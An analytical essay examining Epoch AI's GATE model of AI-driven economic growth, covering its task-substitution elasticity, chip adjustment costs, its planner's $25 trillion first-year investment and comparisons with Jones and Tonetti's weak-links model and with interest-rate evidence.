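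### One number for every pair of tasks

Benzell would probably object to any value of ρ. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, he pointed out that GATE uses a single elasticity for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus, and said he had no idea how anyone would begin to estimate it. Some tasks barely depend on each other, such as recording a podcast and transcribing it, while others are nearly useless apart, such as washing a customer's hair and cutting it. Fradkin agreed, but noted that macroeconomists make this simplification all the time.

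Benzell advised users to choose a value that makes tasks close complements. He thought most pairs of tasks probably substitute for one another fairly well, but he expected the minority of tightly linked tasks to hold back the economy. This is sensible for the late stages of automation, when those tasks may be most of what is left. It could make the model's early stages too slow if AI begins with tasks that other work doesn't depend on.

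Fradkin also said growth could come sooner than a single elasticity implies. AI might take over every task in one production process long before it can do every task in the economy, and a company could then expand that process without hiring anyone. Benzell said that Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, from which GATE takes its approach to tasks, would already allow a different elasticity in each industry.

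Even an accurate average could mislead, because researchers estimate elasticities from small changes. Capital per worker normally changes by a few percent a year, while GATE multiplies the digital workforce many thousands of times. An elasticity describes how easily people can swap one thing for another at the mix they use now, and that ease can disappear as the mix changes. Suppose online language lessons become cheap, and adults who are happy to learn on a screen switch to them. A researcher studying those years would conclude that screens replace teachers easily. But the students left in classrooms might be six-year-olds and people who need hands-on help, and a thousand times more online lessons would do little for them.

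The error could also go the other way. A factory that can't find enough inspectors may eventually redesign its product so that it needs fewer inspections. Firms rarely redesign products in response to a small change in costs, so past data would understate how much they adapt to a large one. The objection is mainly a reason to distrust any precise value of ρ, including the one implied by the 0.3 elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use.

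In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub objected to a fixed ρ, drawing on a 2025 paper by Ide and Talamàs about how the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves. He also worried about large differences in ρ across the economy. He did not ask the developers to solve either problem in this version, but said that some modeling of these changes would make him much more confident in GATE's predictions. The developers acknowledge that real patterns of complementarity are probably much richer than a single constant can represent.

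GATE also leaves out people and AI working together on the same task. Because the model adds Lᵢ and Nᵢ, a digital worker replaces a person and never makes that person better at the task. This does not describe a programmer who writes code with an AI system very well. If such cooperation is common in the tasks that AI cannot do alone, those tasks will be less scarce than they are in GATE.

### Moving workers, new tasks and land

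By default, GATE assumes that anyone whose task AI takes over can immediately do any other task, anywhere in the world. A call center employee in Manila can become a care worker in Oslo without retraining or a visa. The alternative setting ties people to one task for life. Neither Benzell nor Fradkin found these choices satisfying. Epoch AI acknowledges that research on large economic shocks typically finds that workers face substantial obstacles to moving between industries, occupations and regions. It left out intermediate cases because the planner would then have to decide where to send workers while anticipating which tasks AI would take over next.

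The true ceiling presumably lies between the "move" and "stay" rows in the first table, and nearer to "stay" when automation is fast. This especially weakens the default run, because free movement supplies almost half of the potential gain, but a surge within two years gives people hardly any time to retrain. If automation took twenty years, free movement would be a much more realistic assumption, but annual growth would be far lower.

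GATE also has a fixed list of tasks. Golub said work such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs could become more important, and he wanted Epoch AI to discuss in more depth how leaving out new tasks affects the main predictions. The developers noted that some commentators expect new kinds of work to prevent full automation. Benzell could imagine new tasks appearing faster than AI learns to do them, though he considered this unlikely.

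Jones and Tonetti warn that adding tasks to a model like this could easily reduce output, because when all tasks are essential, each additional task is another possible bottleneck. They instead treat most innovation as a new way to do an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. They also tried a version of the model in which new products require new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

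Some things, such as Fradkin's example of beachfront property, remain scarce however many workers there are. GATE can represent such resources with F, but their default weight is zero, so land and minerals do not limit output. Users can raise the weight to 0.3, which lowers the exponent on effective labor from 0.65 to 0.35. Automating 30% of tasks could then raise output at most 1.4-fold before capital expanded, instead of 1.8-fold.

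Benzell and Fradkin would go further and make the fixed resource a close complement to everything else. In the Cobb–Douglas form, its owners always receive the same share of income, and enough labor and capital can make up for a lack of land. If land were a close complement, its owners' share would rise as other inputs became abundant. Land would act like a task that AI can never do and that no displaced worker can move into. Growth could then slow even after full automation, which no setting of ρ in GATE can produce.

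### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti make the most developed case that weak links will keep growth slow. Their model includes automation of both goods production and research, and they base its parameters on US economic history since 1950.

One of their best pieces of evidence concerns computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, that share would have kept growing. A decline is expected when the elasticity is below 1, because the price of an abundant input then falls faster than its use increases. The decline supports GATE's assumption that ρ is negative, but doesn't show how negative it is.

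They also calculate what unlimited automation of some tasks would be worth, using the share s of costs that those tasks account for:

- Rise in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. In terms of ρ, this formula matches GATE's ceiling when workers stay, except that it uses cost shares instead of a share of tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if σ were one half, and by less if it were 0.3. Automating all work done at computers, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would add about 18%. In GATE, the same work would be about half of all labor tasks. With the default ρ and ordinary capital unchanged, automating it would double output if workers stayed and triple it if they moved.

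The gap widens as automation advances. If machines did 95% of tasks in unlimited quantity and people always had to do the rest, output in Jones and Tonetti's model would rise about 3.6-fold, then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%. With GATE's default elasticity, the same formula gives a rise of about 100-fold.

In their first forecast, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth speeds up for decades, because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second forecast, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The authors describe the numbers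 as preliminary, and in an earlier abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the first forecast's income gain by 2060 was 19%.

The speed of automation explains more of the gap between these forecasts and GATE's than the elasticity does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the historical case, and about 4% in the computer case. Under GATE's formula, growth of 23% requires AI to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks in a year. Giving GATE an elasticity of 0.3 at that speed lowers growth from 23% to about 12%. Keeping GATE's elasticity and using the historical speed lowers it to less than 3%. The comparison is rough because the two models count tasks differently. Jones and Tonetti consider 81% of tasks already automated by 2023, including everything that tractors and assembly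 lines do, while GATE starts with 10% automated.

Their model has another constraint on growth that GATE lacks. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch alone doesn't raise productivity. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. In GATE, by contrast, AI can supply a very large number of digital workers for a task soon after learning to do it.

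Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation is the weakest part of their evidence. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the main tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at different dates, a measurement they call "heroic". Most of the forecast depends on how much faster productivity grows for machines than for people. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, the minimum gap in annual growth would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 in private business as a whole.

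Coey objects that the model has little to do with AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, who could directly relieve the shortage of human labor. And it assumes that the relationships behind past growth will survive AI, although AI may make research itself more productive. Coey admits that such additions are far easier to suggest than to model. GATE does have digital workers, but nobody in it can direct research toward a bottleneck either.

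Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version of the paper that the post discusses reaches 13%. This disagreement is also about speed, since the post attributes the difference to automation happening earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

Neither model rules out explosive growth, because in both the limit disappears if machines can eventually do everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Potlogea and Ho expect large effects well before that point.

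### Growth with every add-on switched on

Potlogea and Ho tested their conclusion by turning on all three of GATE's optional frictions at once, including the one that keeps workers from changing tasks. World output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

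This answers critics who thought that the default run depended on workers moving freely. It is less convincing about bottlenecks, because the test left ρ at −0.65. That matters because, in the first table, a low ρ with free movement leaves a substantial gain, and so does the default ρ without movement, but the two pessimistic assumptions together leave very little. Going from 10% to 40% automation without movement can raise output by 50% at the default ρ, before ordinary capital expands. With an elasticity of 0.3, it can raise output by only 12% in total, as much as the economy in Potlogea and Ho's test gains in a single year.

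They worried that adding more bottlenecks would simply force the model to give a more believable answer. That concern is fair for new frictions, but ρ is already in the model, and research on capital and labor gives an independent reason to lower it. A run combining an elasticity of 0.3 with the three add-ons would have been a stricter test of whether economists overrate the Baumol effect.

### Why early results may not settle the value of ρ

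We could infer little about ρ from a bottleneck in one industry alone, even a clear one. Such a bottleneck might occur at a software company where programmers use AI to write 2.8 times as much code, but the company releases only 30% more software because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it for release.

A gap of this size would fit both weak links and GATE's default. If the amount of all other work stays the same, releases rise by 30% with GATE's elasticity of 0.6 when coding accounts for about a third of the cost of a release, or with an elasticity of 0.3 when it accounts for half. Choosing between the two would require knowing coding's share of the cost, which could change as companies reorganize around AI.

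## Why the model invests a fifth of world output at once

In 2025, the first year of GATE's default run, the planner puts about $25 trillion into AI. Potlogea and Ho note that this dwarfs even Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center plan. The world saves about 27% of its output, roughly $30 trillion a year, and GATE's default settings imply that replacing worn-out buildings and machines takes $29 trillion. The planner therefore has to let ordinary capital run down, cut consumption sharply, or do some of both. Epoch AI says a substantial part of the money comes from ordinary investment.

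Epoch AI reports that the planner invests at least a fifth of world output, but its figures don't quite agree. In its launch post, Epoch AI gave 20%, or "nearly $20T/year", and called this level of investment unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho give $25 trillion in their main text and 24% in a note. With GATE's default output of $110 trillion, 20% would be $22 trillion and 24% would be $26 trillion. Epoch AI seems to have rounded world output down to about $100 trillion in the launch post. Potlogea and Ho's figures fit an output of $105 trillion, which Epoch AI lists as the default in one part of the GATE paper and contradicts in another. The 20% and 24% may also come from slightly different versions of the model.

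### What earlier automation is worth

Potlogea and Ho explain the result with a rough calculation. People around the world earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, and AI that could do every task would capture much of this. If such AI arrived a year earlier, it would produce that value for one more year. If that extra year is 14 years away, $50 trillion is worth about $25 trillion today at GATE's default discount rate of 5% a year. GATE's own calculation is much more complicated, but this one gives a sum of the right size.

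In 2024, Sevilla and several colleagues made a fuller version of the argument in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. They put world labor income at $60 trillion and argued that capturing even a fraction of it, before counting any growth, would justify investing trillions in data centers, chip factories and the machines that print circuits onto chips. They also wrote that standard economic models predict growth could speed up tenfold or more once AI replaces most or all human labor, which would multiply output many times over within a few decades. Getting there sooner could then be worth a substantial share of world output. The argument only works if such AI is feasible and if spending more now brings it closer. GATE assumes that both are true and that the planner knows this.

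There is a limit to what the planner will pay, because GATE assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. It measures the welfare from consumption c as:

- (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and its default is 1.45. If today's consumption counts as 1, this expression is zero today and stays below 1/0.45, or about 2.2, however rich people become. A year of unlimited wealth is therefore worth at most 2.2 times a year of current consumption. If that year is 15 years away, discounting reduces its value to about one year's current consumption, or $80 trillion. Spending $25 trillion in 2025 would then be worthwhile if it brought unlimited wealth forward by about four months. This overstates the benefit, since nobody in GATE becomes infinitely rich, but it shows that the planner doesn't need to bring wealth forward by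 many years to justify spending this much.

### How adjustment costs work

Adjustment costs are GATE's brake on this kind of spending. Epoch AI calculates the total bill for new chips like this:

- I_Q = Q/(χ × a × H) × ((a × I_q × H/Q + 1)^χ − 1)

I_Q is the amount the planner spends on chips, and I_q is what the same chips would cost at the base price. Q is the existing stock of computing power, and H is the computing power that a dollar buys at the base price. The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise and defaults to 4. The timescale a defaults to 2 years.

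The formula is easier to read with x standing for the year's new chips as a share of the existing stock. With the default settings, the average price of a new chip, as a multiple of the base price, is:

- ((2x + 1)^4 − 1)/(8x)

If new chips equal 30% of the stock, the average new chip costs (1.6^4 − 1)/2.4, or about 2.3, times the base price. If they equal 100% of the stock, it costs 80/8, or 10, times the base price. The last chip costs even more than the average one, at (2x + 1)^3 times the base price. The table compares this rule for chips with GATE's milder rule for ordinary machines and buildings.

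| New chips, as a share of the stock | Stock after a year, with 30% wearing out | Average price, as a multiple of base | Price of the last chip | Average price for ordinary capital at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | falls by 20% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 30% | stays the same | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 |
| 100% | grows by 70% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 230% | triples | 53 | 176 | 2.2 |
| 545% | grows about sixfold | 460 | 1,680 | 3.7 |

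Since 30% of the chips wear out each year, the planner has to pay 2.3 times the base price just to keep the stock from shrinking. This is odd, because suppliers who produce the same amount every year have no reason to charge a premium for speed.

The evidence for the settings is thin. Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on a sample of 635 chip factory projects from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent has no such source. Economists commonly use 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI chose 4 because expanding chip production is harder. The 30% rate of wear comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average, although replacements installed in 2017 often lasted longer.

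Epoch AI's worked example also overstates the losses under the mild version of the formula. In the example, an economy spends as much on new capital in a year as its existing capital is worth, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year. Epoch AI says adjustment costs would take around 70% of that spending, but the formula gives 27%. With GATE's actual defaults for chips, the loss would be 63%.

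### What $25 trillion buys in GATE

The planner pays even the extreme prices at the bottom of the table. Epoch AI starts the simulation with computing power of 10^28 FLOP a year and assumes that a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP a year, or about $30,000 for one H100, the Nvidia chip it uses as its benchmark. At this price, the starting stock would cost $10 billion. Epoch AI lists no other figure for the stock, so suppose that this is all of it and that the whole $25 trillion goes on chips. Solving the formula then gives additions equal to 545% of the starting stock, or about 1.7 million H100s. These would cost $54 billion at the base price, but the planner pays $25 trillion, which is more than $14 million per chip.

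Part of the $25 trillion goes to research on chips and algorithms, but this makes little difference because the planner could still add 450% to the stock with half the money.

The planner pays such prices partly because a larger stock of chips makes the next expansion cheaper. Multiplying the stock by 16 in one year would cost about 60 times as much as multiplying it by four in each of two years. To build an enormous stock soon, the planner therefore has to start right away and spread the growth over as many years as it can.

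The adjustment costs reduce how many chips the planner gets, but they also help explain why it spends so much so early. Nearly all the money in this example goes on the premium. A lower exponent could raise or lower the $25 trillion, because each chip would be cheaper but the planner would buy more of them.

### Chip prices and the real build-out

The real stock of AI chips has grown much faster than GATE's formula would allow at a reasonable price. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, so the year began with about 5 million. Those 5 million would cost almost $160 billion at GATE's base price.

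Tripling this stock in a year, while replacing the chips that wear out, would cost about $19 trillion under GATE's formula. GATE works in yearly steps, which makes sudden growth look more expensive, but applying the formula continuously through the year would still give more than $7 trillion. At the base price, the same chips would cost about $400 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that technology companies were spending roughly that much each year on AI infrastructure. So the world bought about this many chips in 2025, apparently at close to the base price.

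Costs at individual data centers support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, or 1.6 times GATE's base price. The base price falls as chips improve, so the true premium might be 2 or 2.5. GATE's mildest permitted settings, an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, would still give a premium of about 5 for a tripling.

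Growth has slowed since then, but it's still fast by GATE's standards. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the formula were right, buyers would have been paying at least 15 times the base price throughout the past year.

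This doesn't prove that chips would stay cheap if spending rose fiftyfold. GATE's premium depends only on the stock's percentage growth, so tripling a stock of 5 million chips carries the same premium as tripling one of 500 million. The smaller expansion could use existing factories and spare electricity, while the larger one would need many new factories and power plants. The formula's premium is probably much too high for the amounts companies buy now, and it might be too low for the amounts GATE's planner would buy if chips were cheaper.

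### Actual spending in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI set AI investment at the start of the simulation to $200 billion a year because the major companies spent around $50 billion a quarter in 2024. Spending has risen quickly since. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, about three quarters of it in AI. Their AI investment would then be roughly $525 billion, or half a percent of world output.

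Other companies and governments also buy AI chips, but the five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the others spend in proportion to their share, total spending in 2026 will be about $740 billion. GATE's planner spends more than 30 times that amount in 2025.

Even at the actual level of investment, the companies are struggling to pay for the expansion out of their normal income. Their investment has nearly doubled from earlier years, forcing them to take on unprecedented debt or use cash they could have spent on other things. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the US Federal Reserve have all named the AI boom as a possible risk to growth. GATE has no lenders, so its planner can move a fifth of world output into chips without having to convince a bank that the loan is safe.

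### Electricity, factories and time

If the planner could buy chips at the base price, $25 trillion would pay for nearly 800 million H100s. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made 1 to 2 million in 2024. Electricity would run short as well. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives Epoch AI's estimate that the existing stock, equivalent to 15 million H100s, needs more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At the same rate, 800 million H100s would need more than 500 gigawatts.

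GATE represents none of this directly. Its only physical limit on computing power is the heat that computers give off. Epoch AI assumed that computers can use up to 1% of the Earth's energy budget, which puts the limit at about 400 million times the computing power of 15 million H100s. The developers acknowledge that electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity could restrict growth in ways that the adjustment costs don't fully capture, and they suggest adding both to a later version.

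In their 2024 article, Sevilla and his colleagues had already identified electricity and chips as the two tightest limits on AI training through 2030. They considered electricity the easier one to overcome because many companies can build power plants. Suppliers had also managed expansions of 100 gigawatts before, and they thought this would be possible again with three to five years of planning. New chip factories, by contrast, need large investments and highly specialized workers, and data center chips already take up most of the world's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. They still expected that companies could train a model with 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. This would continue the historical trend but cost far less than GATE's first year of investment.

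Builders also need time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls GATE's $25 trillion result dubious and estimates how long projects of different sizes take:

| What a company has to do | Investment in computing power | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
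| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. At its current pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035. The essay acknowledges that some projects go much faster; xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data center in 122 days.

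The same essay argues that investors prefer to expand in stages, even when they believe in AI. A company that wants a thousand times as much computing power can grow tenfold, see what customers will pay, and then decide whether to do it again. If AI turns out to be less useful than expected, the company has wasted far less money than if it had expanded all at once. In early 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, less than a third of what GATE's planner spends in a year, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

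In GATE, the planner can always get more chips within the year by paying more, although a real chip factory can't be finished within a few months at any price. Early investment might still be large if the model included construction times, because a planner that expects to need hundreds of factories would want to order them all immediately. But the planner would have to stop ordering once builders had all the work they could handle, instead of going on to pay $14 million for a chip.

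### Is the world underinvesting?

Potlogea and Ho think the gap between investment in GATE and actual investment is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. If the model is even close to right, they argue, current spending is too cautious and fears of a bubble are misplaced. They qualify this claim because AI may harm people who have no say in the investment, and GATE doesn't count such harm.

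GATE's optional frictions explain only part of the gap. Turning on the R&D wedge barely changes the 2025 figure, and adding uncertainty about how far automation can go reduces it only from 24% of output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho also suggest that some investors may expect strict regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, while others may follow the crowd or find it hard to imagine that the world could change so much.

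If such fears and habits are holding investors back, the world could be underinvesting, because the benefits would be as large as GATE assumes. But Potlogea and Ho also mention uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and they admit that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see. In that case, investors are right to spend less. For example, an investor considering a data center can see that it can't automate bricklaying or hotel cleaning without robots that nobody has built yet.

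An error in GATE more likely explains most of the gap. Epoch AI's launch post attributed unrealistic predictions like the 20% figure to the assumption that software alone can replace people at every task. If that is the cause, we can't infer much about investors from the gap unless GATE's planner still spends trillions after someone adds robots to the model. The world could also be underinvesting by much less than GATE implies. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030* expects the most advanced models to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by then, and argues that these will be justified if AI raises productivity enough.

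Returns on the existing investment offer one test. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay off:

- yearly AI revenue ≥ investment/useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital

If chips last a little over three years, as they do in GATE, and investors want a 10% return, the $525 billion spent in 2026 would have to bring in about $210 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and maintenance. An investment of $25 trillion would have to bring in $10 trillion a year, equal to a fifth of all the wages in the world, on top of those costs. The case that the world is underinvesting in AI becomes much stronger if revenue comfortably exceeds the requirement while spending keeps doubling, and weaker if chips sit idle or become obsolete sooner than expected.

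Profits could still understate the benefits of AI investment, because competition may pass most of those benefits on to customers. AI companies could then lose money on investments that make everyone else richer. Measuring how much more the customers produce would help to detect this. High spending may not show that cloud companies expect high returns either, since they may be investing mainly to avoid losing customers to each other.

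Disappointing revenue in the next few years wouldn't refute GATE either, because its planner invests long before AI earns much. A better test is whether more computing power lets AI take over more kinds of work, especially physical work, and how much the necessary robots cost. If robots turn out to be cheap and AI learns to control them mainly through more computation, investors will have been too cautious. But if each new physical task instead needs years of data collection and expensive machinery, most of the $25 trillion would have gone to chips with too few productive uses.

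## One decision-maker who knows the future

The share of the world's output spent on AI depends on separate decisions by companies, lenders, governments and households, who mostly don't know what the others will do or what AI will be able to do in ten years. GATE replaces them all with a single social planner, and the $25 trillion figure depends heavily on the goals and knowledge the model gives this planner.

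### What the planner maximizes

Epoch AI writes the planner's goal like this:

- maximize ∫₀^∞ e^(−(β − g_L)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

The first factor gives later years less weight. In it, β (beta) is the 5% discount rate and g_L is population growth, 0.25% a year, which slightly offsets the discount because more people will be alive to enjoy later consumption. The second factor is the measure of welfare described earlier, applied to an average person's consumption c in year t.

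With η at its default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. The planner therefore takes consumption from people today and gives it to their much richer successors only because the return is so large. Epoch AI started from a survey of 2,735 estimates of how readily households shift consumption from one year to another. The average implies an η of about 1.7. Epoch AI chose a lower value because households in richer countries shift consumption more readily, and people in GATE become very rich.

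The same number sets the planner's attitude to risk. At 1.45, the planner would accept a coin flip that either doubled everyone's consumption or cut it by 40%. Few families would take that bet, and Epoch AI notes that studies of financial decisions find substantially more caution than other economic studies do. But a user who makes the planner more cautious also makes it less willing to wait for consumption.

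The program finds the best plan by adjusting 800 numbers together, five for each of 160 years. Four of the five divide output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, and the fifth divides effective compute between training and inference. So spending in 2025 is one part of a plan that runs into the 2180s. It is not constrained by what companies spent in 2024, which Epoch AI gives as the reason the model's first years do not match the real economy.

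The default settings also make ordinary capital a poor investment at the start. An extra dollar of buildings and machines raises yearly output by 8.6 cents (0.35 × 110/450), but 6.5 cents' worth wears out each year. The return is about 2%, well below the 5% discount rate. Even without AI, the planner would let the capital stock shrink until the return reached 5%, so some of the money for chips comes from investment it would have cut anyway.

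### Perfect foresight and rational expectations

The planner has perfect foresight, so it knows that AI will eventually do every task, how much effective compute each task takes, and how quickly research will improve chips and algorithms.

Rational expectations, a more common assumption in economics, is less demanding than perfect foresight. People with rational expectations use whatever information they have. They can be unsure about the future and often wrong, but they don't consistently err in one direction. A good fire insurer, for example, has a fair idea of how many houses will burn down next year, but it would need perfect foresight to know which ones.

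A large gap between the planner's spending and that of real investors is poor evidence that the investors are irrational, because the planner has information that nobody in 2025 could have had. Suppose GATE's default run turns out to be right, but the evidence in 2025 justified giving such a future only a 10% chance. Investors who spent far less than the planner would have made no mistake they could have avoided at the time.

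### When a market would make the same choices

A planner can be a reasonable description of a market economy, because economists have long known that under certain conditions, competitive markets lead to the same result as a planner who maximizes welfare. For example, if more chips would be worth more than they cost, buyers will pay for them and someone will build the factory. But the conditions are strict. No firm can have the power to set prices, people must be able to trade and insure against every future outcome, and nobody's decisions can help or harm others without payment.

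In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub suggested telling readers that, apart from research spillovers, the planner's solution is the same as the market's if markets are complete enough. Epoch AI claims more cautiously that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive.

The match fails for research because ideas spread. If a lab with a tenth of the world's chips finds an algorithm that is 10% more efficient, the planner counts the gain on all the chips, while the lab counts only the gain on its own chips plus whatever it can charge others before they copy the idea. The lab will therefore spend less on research than the planner would. Golub pointed out that the match could hold even for research if markets for intellectual property paid inventors the full value of their ideas.

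Golub also listed harms that AI companies don't pay for, including political instability and the loss of control over weapons and biohazards. GATE leaves these out, so its planner may choose more research than one that accounted for them. Golub didn't think it was obvious that the world does too little AI research, and he thought slowing it down might be good for society.

Market power could also make the market's outcome differ from the planner's. The only seller of good digital workers might offer fewer of them to keep the price high, while the planner always runs as many as the chips allow. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE may exaggerate the growth of the digital workforce for this reason.

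### Who saves, and why

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell called the treatment of saving his last and most important topic. GATE's household never ages, so it can cut consumption in 2025 and be sure of enjoying the results in 2040. A 75-year-old has much less reason to do this. Younger people might save less too, because there is little point in saving for a retirement in which everything will be cheap. The planner's preferences allow for some of this second effect, but Benzell thought they probably understate it. He also thought lower saving could severely limit the money available for new chips and machines.

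Automation also changes who receives income. Benzell put workers' share of income today at about two thirds, and full automation would move all of it to the owners of capital. As automation spreads, investment will rise if owners save more of an extra dollar than workers do, and fall if they save less. GATE can't represent either case because its single household receives all the income.

Some people might save more because they expect transformative AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca models households that expect control over AI labor to go to the already wealthy. Each household therefore has a reason to build up wealth before the others do, although they can't all increase their share. GATE doesn't include this motive because its single planner has no one to compete with.

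About a year before the podcast, Benzell had advised Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate. They could then try out any theory of saving, or represent a government that runs large deficits or pays for a crash program of AI development. This would make the model easier to understand, but it wouldn't eliminate the $25 trillion. The world already saves about $30 trillion a year, so a planner with a fixed saving rate could spend nearly all of it on AI and let buildings and machines wear out. Users would also need to set how much of the saving can go to AI.

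### Rival labs and rival countries

Benzell suggested dividing GATE's training figures by five because real labs duplicate each other's training, which a single planner would never do. He admired GATE's modeling of the split between training and inference, but argued that the main reason to model it is to find out whether competing companies get it wrong, for instance by each training a similar model and leaving too few chips to run any of them. GATE can't show this because its planner always chooses the best split.

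Competition can also make companies spend too much in total. Benzell compared a race between labs to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only one wins. If five labs each spend $50 billion to win a market worth $200 billion, together they spend $50 billion more than it is worth. Golub similarly argued that when the winner takes nearly everything, the hope of future monopoly profits works like a subsidy for research, at least in the short run.

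Fradkin guessed that the opposite problem is bigger. Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have argued that the world invests far too little in them because inventors capture so little of the gain. Both problems can exist at once. Labs may spend too much on training similar models and too little on basic research that everyone could use. In that case, GATE could be roughly right about total spending but still overestimate how quickly AI improves, because real companies would get less progress for each dollar.

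Countries don't act as a single decision-maker either. Benzell noted that governments disagree about where production should take place and how much to invest in the future. The model's planner can put every chip where electricity is cheapest and share every new algorithm with the whole world, whereas real governments restrict chip exports and build factories at home even when foreign ones are cheaper. Rivalry could also push spending up if governments saw AI as an arms race, so it is unclear whether assuming a single planner makes GATE's spending estimates too high or too low.

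### Interest rates as a check

GATE doesn't calculate prices, wages or interest rates, because a planner doesn't need them. Epoch AI regards this as a limitation and names a market version of the model as its first direction for future work. Market prices would be especially useful because they depend on what investors expect, so a forecast for 2040 could be tested against today's prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose such a test. People who expect to be much richer in future have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates must rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Expecting AI to kill everyone has the same effect, since nobody would save for a future they didn't expect to see. Either way, if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would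 be high.

The standard formula uses the same two preferences as GATE's planner:

- r = β + η × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. Chow and colleagues illustrate the formula with a discount rate of 1% and an η of 1. The last column shows the formula's result with GATE's defaults.

| Growth of consumption per person | Real interest rate, Chow and colleagues' values | Real interest rate, GATE's defaults |
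|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 19.5% |
| 30% | 31% | 48.5% |

A long-term bond pays roughly the average of the rates that investors expect over its life. If investors shared the planner's foresight, and consumption per person were about to grow by 10% a year for a decade, a ten-year bond would have to pay almost 20% after inflation. Chow and colleagues put the actual rate in rich countries in 2023 at about 2%. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong about it.

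The first row of the table shows another problem. At ordinary growth rates, GATE's planner would demand 6.5% interest on a safe loan, far more than real lenders do. A user could bring that rate closer to real ones by lowering the discount rate, but this would make the planner more patient, and it would then put even more money into AI.

Benzell pointed out that most government debt is short-term, so if interest rates did reach 20%, governments would soon have to refinance it at the higher rates, perhaps while supporting people who had lost their jobs. GATE has no government, and its planner can invest through such a period without a debt crisis.

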